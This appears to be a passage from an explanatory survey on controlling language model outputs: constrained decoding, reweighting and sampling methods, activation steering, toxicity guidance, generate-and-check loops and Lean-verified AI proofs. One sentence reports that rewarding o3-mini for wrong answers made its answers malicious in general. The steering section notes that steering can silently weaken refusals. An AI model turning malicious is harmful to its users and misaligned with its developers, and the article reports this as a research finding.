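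A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't track brackets that can nest to any depth. Enforcing that kind of rule requires a context-free grammar, which builds larger structures out of smaller ones, and a parser that reads the text as the model writes it. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used such a parser to list the legal tokens at each step. The method works with greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, but it needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which OpenAI did not give its customers. OpenAI now runs constrained decoding on its own servers, and open-source programs such as Outlines and XGrammar do the same for open models.

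Much of the engineering goes into matching the model's tokens to the grammar's symbols, because one token may cover several symbols or only part of one (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025). For example, a model may have a single token for a quotation mark followed by a colon. If the software allows only tokens that match one symbol each, the model has to write the text as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy and describes a method that avoids them with little or no loss of speed.

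Left-to-right generation makes the form of an output easier to guarantee, because the text so far never has gaps and an ordinary parser can check it. Diffusion models fill in tokens in any order, and researchers have only recently developed grammar constraints for them.

### What can still break

Masking guarantees that a valid ending exists, but not that the model will reach it before the length limit. A model writing JSON can keep opening brackets, each legal, until the software cuts it off. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write that, to their knowledge, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service all have this weakness.

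Their remedy also accounts for the remaining length. Working backwards from the end, the software calculates which states can still reach a valid ending with one token left, with two left, and so on. It then blocks any token after which the output could no longer finish within the limit. This guarantees a valid output within the limit, but the content may be wrong. If the limit is six tokens and the correct answer is {"x": 4200}, the software has to close the bracket after "42". The result is valid JSON, but the number is a hundredth of the correct value, and nothing in the output would indicate the error to a program reading it.

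Masking can also lead to dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that masking assumes there is always at least one legal next token. A parser for a grammar can check this, but some rules are harder to check in advance. Suppose a model is filling in a Sudoku grid and the software blocks only numbers that already appear in the same row, column or box. An early 5 may pass this check but make the puzzle unsolvable, so that several cells later no legal number is left. The software must then go back and delete tokens.

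The guarantee also covers only what the rule includes. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, had models write files in TOML, a format for program settings. Without constraints, 10.2% of Qwen-2.5-32B's files were invalid. Enforcing a complete TOML grammar reduced this to 6.6%. The grammar could not prevent conflicting keys, such as two different values for the same setting, because whether a key conflicts depends on the file's earlier contents, not its syntax.

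### How masking changes the answer

Suppose an online form asks for a country in North America but accepts only "Canada" and "United Arab Emirates". The model begins with "United" 90% of the time and with "Canada" 10% of the time. After "United", it nearly always continues with "States", and with "Arab Emirates" only 1% of the time. After "Canada", it stops 90% of the time and otherwise adds something that the form doesn't accept.

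Both opening words are allowed, so masking doesn't change their probabilities, and the model still picks "United" 90% of the time. When it does, the software blocks "States" and leaves only "Arab Emirates", so the form receives "United Arab Emirates".

To find out what the model would have answered if it had happened to give an accepted answer, multiply the probabilities along each path.

| Answer | Probability without constraints | Share of valid answers | Share with masking |
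|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| Canada | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 90.9% | 10% |

Without constraints, the model writes "Canada" ten times as often as "United Arab Emirates", but masking reverses the preference, making "United Arab Emirates" nine times as common. Under greedy decoding, the masked model always starts with "United", so it always gives the wrong answer.

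Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0, it had to finish with 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same example for a model that assigns every string the same probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

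*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measures the distortion as the share of probability that masking assigns to the wrong outputs. In the country example, this share is 81%. With Qwen3-8B and JSON formats that allowed between 3 and 24 different texts, it ranged from 17% to 68%. It reached 99.6% for strings of 16 balanced brackets, an extreme case because the unconstrained model would have written a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

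### The exact rule and its cost

The distortion disappears if the software also takes into account what is likely to follow each token. The exact probability of a next token y is

p(y | text so far, rule) = p(y) · w(y) / Σ p(y′) · w(y′)

Here p(y) is the model's ordinary probability for y, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens y′. The weight w(y) is the probability that the finished text would obey the rule if the model wrote y and then continued without constraints. For "United" the weight is 0.01 and for "Canada" it is 0.9, which gives the correct shares of 9.1% and 90.9%. This weighting keeps valid outputs in the model's own proportions, so a valid text that was three times as likely as another stays three times as likely. *AdapTrack* (2025) also aims to preserve these proportions.

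Masking gives every legal token a weight of 1 and every illegal token a weight of 0. Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact only if all legal tokens have the same true weight. This is nearly true when the model would follow the format anyway, because all the likely tokens then have weights close to 1. Developers who use constrained decoding should therefore still describe the format in the prompt.

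The weights are hard to compute because w(y) is a sum over every valid way to continue the text. If ten tokens are legal at each of the next 50 positions, there are 10⁵⁰ continuations. Normally, the software could use the grammar's structure to split such a sum into small parts and reuse the results. Park and colleagues explain that this doesn't work here because the network's probability for the last token can depend on every token before it, so too little of the work can be shared between continuations.

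A simpler language model would not always help. Nie and colleagues prove that computing the weight exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, even if the model ignores context and gives each token a fixed probability. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which is usually harder than finding one.

Training can't remove this obstacle either. A text can be easy to check once finished, even though the next token is too hard for a standard model to work out while writing it. For example, it is easy to check the prime factors of a large number but hard to find them. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* allows only one exception, a model whose number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Fine-tuning a model on valid examples may teach it to produce valid text more often, but can't be expected to reproduce the exact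 distribution.

### Learning from earlier attempts

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without constraints and the software discards its outputs until one is valid. In the country example, 9.9% of attempts are valid, so this takes about ten attempts on average. For the bracket strings, it would take about ten million.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with masking and corrects the weights after each attempt. Suppose the first attempt produces "United Arab Emirates". The software had to block 99% of the probability after "United", so it lowers that word's weight from 1 to 0.01. "Canada" keeps its weight of 1, so the chance of starting with "United" falls from 90% to 8.3% (0.009/0.109). Once an attempt produces "Canada", the software lowers that weight to 0.9, and the chance of "United" rises to the exact value, 9.1%.

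Longer texts have far more paths to explore. Park and colleagues proved that ASAp eventually reaches the exact distribution, but after 2,000 attempts per problem with Mistral-7B, it had barely moved closer on some problems. Its effect on correctness was mixed. On one programming problem, 1,588 of the 2,000 programs from ASAp were correct, compared with 12 from masking. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363, because the bias from masking happened to favour the right answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes ASAp as impractical because it converges so slowly. The paper's method instead starts from a valid text and improves it through repeated random changes.

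Nie and colleagues tried a correction that takes less computation and looks only one token ahead. It reduced the distortion by 14% for bracket strings and slowed the model by less than 1%, but it increased the distortion for some JSON formats.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Another method generates many versions of the text in parallel. Lew, Tan and colleagues proposed it for language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023), and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues developed it further in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025).

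Suppose the software starts 100 copies of the country answer. With masking, about 90 begin with "United" and 10 with "Canada". At the next step, the software multiplies each copy's weight by the total probability of the legal tokens, which is 0.01 after "United" and 0.9 after "Canada". The 90 "United" copies now have a combined weight of 0.9, and the 10 "Canada" copies have 9. The software then draws 100 new copies in proportion to these weights, so about nine begin with "United" and 91 with "Canada", which is the correct ratio.

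The correction works only if at least one copy begins with the right word. With five copies, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all of them begin with "United", in which case reweighting cannot recover "Canada". With 20 copies, the chance is 12%. The method becomes exact as the number of copies grows, but each additional copy requires more computation.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecule design. It allowed small open models to outperform models more than eight times as large. Some of this gain came from undoing the distortion, and some came from checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running unfinished code on a test case. The software lowered the weight of copies that failed these checks.

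Dang and colleagues reduced the number of copies needed by using a simpler model to estimate which tokens were likely to lead to a valid ending, and favoring those tokens.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which writes text by moving at random among a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own token probabilities. What it writes next depends only on its current state, so the software can work backwards from the end of the text, calculating the chance of a valid ending from each state with one token left, then with two, and so on. With 128 hidden states and an automaton of 50 states, it needs at most 6,400 numbers for each position, one for each pair of states, however many continuations there are.

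In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) train an HMM on text from the language model and use it only to estimate the weights w(y). The language model still supplies p(y).

An earlier method, Ctrl-G, did the same for deterministic automata, in which each text follows a single path. Some short rules require enormous deterministic automata. If the 20th token from the end must be a keyword, a deterministic automaton needs about a million states, whereas a nondeterministic one, which may have several paths for the same text, needs about 20. Adding up the probabilities of all these paths would count some texts more than once. Sun and Meel's method, NFA-LM, avoids this by drawing random samples of valid endings and counting only one path for each text.

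They tested it on 500 tasks that asked for a natural text containing certain words and obeying a difficult rule, such as having a keyword on both sides of the word "and". GPT-5.6 Luna graded the quality of the valid outputs from 1 to 4.

| Model and method | Rule satisfied | Average time (seconds) | Quality of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 61.2% | 1.9 | 2.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
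| Gemma-4-E2B, masking (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Masking and NFA-LM both satisfied every rule, but masking produced much worse text. In one example, the model with masking finished a good sentence about an actress curling her hair without a required keyword. It then repeated "end" until it was close to the length limit, and only then added the keyword. NFA-LM worked the keyword into the sentence.

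The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from masking in ordinary use. The prompts for the three constrained methods did not mention the rule, so the model's predictions did not take it into account. The quality scores for Ctrl-G and the two prompt-only models also cover only the tasks they completed, which may have been easier.

NFA-LM guarantees that any text it returns obeys the rule, even if its estimates are inaccurate. At the last position, nothing remains to be estimated, so the software checks each candidate token exactly and gives it a weight of 1 or 0. Poor weights at earlier positions can still make the text unnatural or leave the software with no token to choose.

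The guarantee for the distribution is weaker, because Sun and Meel limit the error in estimating the HMM's weights but not the difference between the HMM and the language model it imitates. Their method also doesn't cover context-free grammars. The running time of the best known algorithm of this type for such grammars can grow with the 57th power of the text's length, so doubling the length could multiply the time by more than 10¹⁷.

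### Do required formats make answers worse?

Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Part of the problem was the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so its reasoning came too late to help.

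The company .txt, which develops Outlines, disputed the finding in a blog post, *Say What You Mean*. It blamed the study's prompts, repeated three of the tasks with better ones, and found that constrained answers were more accurate than free ones. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but its objection is reasonable, since a prompt that works for free text may not suit JSON. A developer can avoid the field-order problem by putting the reasoning before the answer, or by leaving the reasoning unconstrained and applying the format only to the final answer.

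Biagiola and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm in programming. They tested a constraint that blocks type errors in the language TypeScript, such as using text where a number belongs. Six models wrote solutions to 159 problems, with and without the constraint. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems without it and 72.3% with it. The constraint lowered the share of correct programs in nearly every comparison and didn't significantly raise it for any model.

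This happened because the checker rejected some valid programs. It didn't support certain TypeScript features, including calling a function defined later in the program. Of the 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints and that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982 (23%). In one case, the model started to call isPalindrome, a function it would normally have defined later. The checker blocked the name after "is", so the model called isNaN instead, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model got stuck in a loop until it ran out of time or tokens.

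Biagiola and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward two of the models for programs the checker accepted. This reduced the number of timeouts, but the constrained models still did no better than the unconstrained ones. *GrammarRL* (2026) also trains the model under the constraint, but rewards the quality of the whole output, so the model can learn which legal openings lead to good endings.

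A constraint that accepts every valid output can help. In the TOML experiment, Biagiola and colleagues compared the complete grammar with versions that forbade one harmless feature. The table shows the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference solution.

| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
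| Comments forbidden | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Space before "=" forbidden | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors without it. The largest model made almost none, so it gained nothing. Forbidding comments did no harm. But when the grammar forbade the space before the equals sign, the largest model almost always ran out of time or tokens, even though that space doesn't change a TOML file's meaning.

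## How far the content of an output can be controlled

Constrained decoding works because a parser can check from the text alone whether a valid ending is still possible. No grammar allows the same check for truth, which depends on facts outside the text, or for harmlessness. A filter that blocks slurs, for example, also blocks a history lesson that quotes them and misses a cruel remark made in polite words.

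Developers control a model's answers only indirectly, by choosing its training texts, rewards and instructions, and nobody can fully predict how these will affect its answers to new questions. When OpenAI's researchers rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, for example, its answers became malicious in general. Impossibility theorems, such as Xu and colleagues' on hallucination, don't show how often a particular method fails, so researchers have to measure that.

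### Instructions, training and steering

The simplest way to influence content is to ask for what you want. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for reading passages at one of five levels of difficulty. They measured difficulty as a US school grade, averaging four readability formulas based on features such as sentence length and word complexity. Only 21% to 32% of the passages fell within the requested range.

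The instruction moved the difficulty of the models' passages in the right direction but tended to move it too far. The passages were about two to three grades too easy at the two easiest levels and about nine to twelve grades too hard at the two hardest.

Further training, such as preference training against toxicity, changes the network's parameters, so its effect doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt. Developers can adjust all the parameters or use LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Either way, each new requirement needs new training.

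Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the network's activations as it writes. To find a steering direction, researchers commonly record the activations for prompts that bring out a behaviour and for prompts that suppress it, then subtract one average from the other. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here v is the direction scaled to length one, n is a scaling factor for the layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. Unlike an instruction, steering can be adjusted in small steps by changing α.

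*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and training, for making two small Gemma 2 models express a given concept in their answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was. The table shows how much six of the methods changed these scores on the smaller model.

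| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Instruction written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Steering, learned direction and strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

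A-PSR had the strongest effect, but the answers it produced often strayed from the request. The tailored instruction had a weaker effect and did much less damage. Yang and colleagues also measured knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals, and no steering method beat the tailored instruction on either model without greater side effects overall. Both models date from 2024, and the ranking could differ for larger models.

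Side effects also grew when the prompts were in languages other than English. Simple steering brought out the concept about as strongly as it did in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that how well steering works also varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer.

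In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour affects others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as giving concise answers, taking the initiative and detecting harmful intent, and steered three open models towards each one they could reliably change (47 to 52, depending on the model). Another model then scored the outputs for all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average.

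Some of these effects are hard to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever one is used for steering. Similarity accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so the overlap between concepts that Li and colleagues described in their work on toxicity is probably only part of the cause. Developers sometimes check whether a new direction is similar to the one for refusing harmful requests, but in these tests low similarity was no evidence that steering would leave refusals intact.

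About 64% of the variation in side effects lay along a single line from elaborate to terse answers. Ong and colleagues also predicted, without steering the model, whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right in 68% to 78% of cases. That accuracy could help a developer decide what to test, but it is too low to guarantee the outcome.

### Weighting tokens by a predicted attribute

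Guided decoding adjusts the probabilities of the next token according to how the text is likely to turn out. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early version, combined a language model with a small "expert" model trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. A token got a high probability only if it was likely under the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert. Because the method needed only the main model's output probabilities, it could also guide GPT-3.

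The exact rule for guaranteeing form also applies to content if each token is weighted by the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute, such as being harmless. Computing that probability means considering every possible continuation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) avoids this by predicting the continuations with a hidden Markov model (HMM), the same kind of simple model that NFA-LM uses for formal rules.

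The TRACE method also needs a very simple definition of harmlessness. It gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.2 and all the other words in a sentence have a weight of 1, the sentence scores 0.2, wherever the word appears. TRACE can then calculate the exact average score of all the HMM's continuations. But "You're an idiot" and "She never called anyone an idiot" can only get different scores if the weights of their other words differ.

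Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. PPO and DPO train a model further. Diversity is the proportion of distinct word pairs, so a lower value means more repetitive text.

| Method | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
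| DPO | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |

TRACE reduced toxicity as much as DPO without making the text less diverse. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the low perplexity of the PPO and DPO models isn't necessarily an advantage. TRACE made generation only about 10% slower, and once the HMM exists, adding a new attribute takes about ten seconds of training. The figures for DExperts and PPO come from earlier papers, so small differences may not be meaningful. With the best methods in the table, one prompt in 38 still led to a toxic text within 25 attempts.

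A developer who wants less toxicity can strengthen the guidance. If c is the HMM's estimate that the text will be harmless, TRACE can replace it with

c′ = σ(α · ln[c / (1 − c)])

At α = 1, c′ equals c. Larger values of α push estimates below 0.5 towards 0 and those above 0.5 towards 1. Suppose the language model gives "arena" a probability of 60% and a comma 10%, and the HMM's estimates are 0.4 for "arena" and 0.8 for the comma. At α = 1, the products are 0.24 and 0.08, so "arena" is three times as likely as the comma. At α = 5, the estimates become 0.12 and 0.999 and the products 0.07 and 0.10, so the comma is now more likely, even though it fits the sentence less well.

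In 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues, from the same group at the University of California, Los Angeles, found in *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation* that this can ruin the text. In the real case behind this example, the HMM overestimated the chance that "arena" would continue with "of bloodshed", so TRACE suppressed a harmless word. When they raised α from 1 to 5 with the original HMM, perplexity rose from 36.7 to 206.6.

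Guidance from the HMM also favoured stopping early, which avoids toxicity in a way no user would want. One of the HMM's hidden states produced only the end-of-text token and had a perfect score for harmlessness, since a text that has ended can't become toxic. With this guidance, 6.45% of outputs had three words or fewer.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues blame likelihood training, which fitted the HMM to samples of GPT-2's text. An HMM is far too simple to match GPT-2, so this is another case of misspecification. When they instead trained HMMs to match the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to texts, the share of very short outputs fell to between 0.34% and 0.47%, and perplexity stayed below 28 at α = 3. This made stronger guidance usable, but it still depended on a classifier that scores words one by one.

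### Reachable and controllable outputs

All these methods assume that some setting of the controls will produce the desired output. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs govern systems such as robots, can be used to test whether such a setting exists. In January 2026, *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues) applied control theory to generative models.

Control can be defined for any measurable property of the output, such as its length. The reachable set contains every value that a user can obtain from a given starting point by choosing among the allowed inputs. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting point. For example, if a conversation can open in four ways and the user then asks for a sentence of one to ten words, a length of five words is reachable from one opening if at least one of the ten requests produces a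 five-word sentence after it. That length is controllable if this is true for all four openings.

| Opening | Sentence lengths the user can obtain |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 2, 3, 5 |
| "Hi" | 2, 3, 8 |
| "Hello" | 2, 5, 8 |
| "Hey" | 3, 5, 8 |

No length is reachable from all four openings, so the controllable set is empty. If we allow a quarter of the openings to fail, the set becomes {2, 3, 5, 8}, the lengths reachable from three of them. Cheng and colleagues call this an α-controllable set, where α is the share of openings that may fail.

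Nobody can try every input, so they estimate these sets from random samples. To find, with confidence 1 − δ, every value that appears with probability at least p from one starting point, the number of samples must be at least

m = ln(N/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

where N is the number of possible values, and m must also be at least N. With ten values, p = 5% and 95% confidence, 104 samples are enough. The formula holds for any model and requires no access to its internals. But it ignores values rarer than p, which matters for safety. With only two values, toxic and non-toxic, and p = 0.1%, it takes about 3,700 samples, and an insult that appears once in 10,000 answers could still go undetected.

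In the main experiment, the user asked three small models for a story with a target formality between 0 and 1, as measured by a separate scoring model. After each attempt, the user told the model the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, even with α set at 10%. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not. The models also often overshot, going from too formal to too informal, even though the feedback included both the target and the latest score.

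A model that can reach every value may still follow requests inaccurately. For example, a user might have to ask for a formality of 0.5 to get 0.8. Larger Qwen models were more controllable, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Random stories with evenly spread scores would miss by 0.33.

Results also depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length, but poor at matching a requested level of formality. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, and their guarantees apply only to the inputs, starting points and measurements that the tester chose. The models were small, so the results are weak evidence about today's best assistants, but a developer could run the same test on those.

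### Generating and checking

Software can also let the model write freely, check each draft and release only a draft that passes. How much this helps depends on the model and the checker. Suppose 30% of drafts are right, and the checker passes every right draft and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it passes 300 right ones and 35 of the 700 wrong ones. About 10% of the accepted drafts (35/335) are wrong, compared with 70% of all drafts.

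In general, if a share g of drafts is right and the checker passes a share f of the wrong ones,

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − g) · f / [g + (1 − g) · f]

| Drafts that are right | Accepted answers wrong, f = 5% | Accepted answers wrong, f = 1% | Accepted answers wrong, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 30% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 5% | 48.7% | 16.0% | 0 |
| 1% | 83.2% | 49.7% | 0 |

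The same checker is much less useful on hard questions, where right drafts are rare and most of what gets through is wrong. More attempts don't help, because each new draft has the same chance of being a wrong one that passes. A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With two such checkers at f = 5%, only 0.25% of wrong drafts would pass both, and at g = 30% the share of wrong answers would fall to 0.6%. A second checker that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. Consistency checks have this weakness, since they pass any error the model makes twice.

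Developers often use a language model to check drafts, but it can give different results for the same draft. Zhou and colleagues' closed-loop design, from September 2026, avoids this by using ordinary code for the check. The model writes or edits a passage, and the code calculates its reading grade. If the grade is outside the target range, the code prompts the model to use simpler or harder words, different sentence structures, or both. The code keeps an edit only if the grade has reached the range or moved closer to its middle, and it stops after five rounds.

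The code also checks that the edited passage keeps the original's content, using the score

fidelity = 0.45 · (share of names kept) + 0.35 · (share of numbers kept) + 0.20 · (share of keywords kept)

An edit normally has to score at least 0.72, though the limit is 0.85 for some small edits.

GPT-5 mini reached the target range in 31.6% of cases with a single prompt and 92.5% with this loop. Grok 4.1 Fast went from 21.1% to 98.8%. Both needed fewer than two rounds of editing on average. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models wrote new passages from the single prompts but edited existing ones in the loop, but the difference is large.

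For the reading grade, f is zero because the code calculates the grade and never counts a passage outside the range as a success. A program can therefore withhold the few passages that fail. But the experiment judged success by the same formula that guided the loop, and Zhou and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether people would find the passages easier or harder to read.

The fidelity check is much weaker. The paper gives the example of an edit that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", which keeps the number but reverses the meaning. Under the formula, a passage that kept every name and keyword but only one number in five would score exactly 0.72. Actual passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93, so the loop wasn't deleting content on that scale, but a high score doesn't mean the facts are still correct.

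### When the checker is sound

In the last column of the table, the checker never passes a wrong draft, so every accepted answer is right, however unreliable the model is. Sound checkers exist for some kinds of content, including the factors of a large number. Programs called proof assistants can also check a mathematical proof if every step is written in a formal language. Lean is the most prominent proof assistant in recent AI work.

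In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and both companies published Lean proofs. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can avoid exponential time, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ.

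The provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Any mistakes the model made along the way don't matter if the final proof passes Lean's check, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

The guarantee applies to the theorem as written in the Lean file, so people still have to judge whether that theorem states what they meant. A small slip in wording can make a statement trivial. "There is an algorithm that is fast for every n" would be a major result, whereas "for every n, there is an algorithm that is fast" is easy to prove. For any fixed number of switches, there are finitely many puzzles, so an algorithm could look up the answers in a stored table. Lean would correctly accept a proof of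 the second statement, even if the accompanying paper claimed the first.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that reviewers should also check which axioms and outside files a proof relies on. A proof that assumes its own conclusion as an axiom can be logically valid but worthless.

The ETH proofs show how the formal statement and the paper can differ. OpenAI's paper gives a running time of roughly 2 to the power

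n · log log n / √(log n)

while its Lean theorem has (log log n)² in place of log log n. In both cases the exponent grows more slowly than n, so either version refutes the hypothesis, but Lean didn't check the faster time in the paper. Anthropic's files include the warning that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). AI models made that comparison instead, so this part of the process had an unsound checker.

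Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out that the step between the two was informal, and in November reported checks that filled the gap, although some of the connecting steps are still in prose. Toledo concludes that the match between the Lean definition of the hypothesis and the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

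Statements about running time are especially awkward to formalize. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the probabilistic argument in a classic proof is fairly easy to put into Lean. The hard part is showing that a computer can combine a few strings of bits in a reasonable time, a step so obvious that the author didn't mention it when explaining the proof in January 2025. The more definitions a formal statement needs, the more a reader has to check by eye.

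A simpler proof makes it easier to know what has been proved, because mathematicians can follow it using the ordinary definition of 3-SAT, without relying on the Lean statement. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted versions that aim for simplicity instead of the fastest running time. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler proof a month after the announcements.
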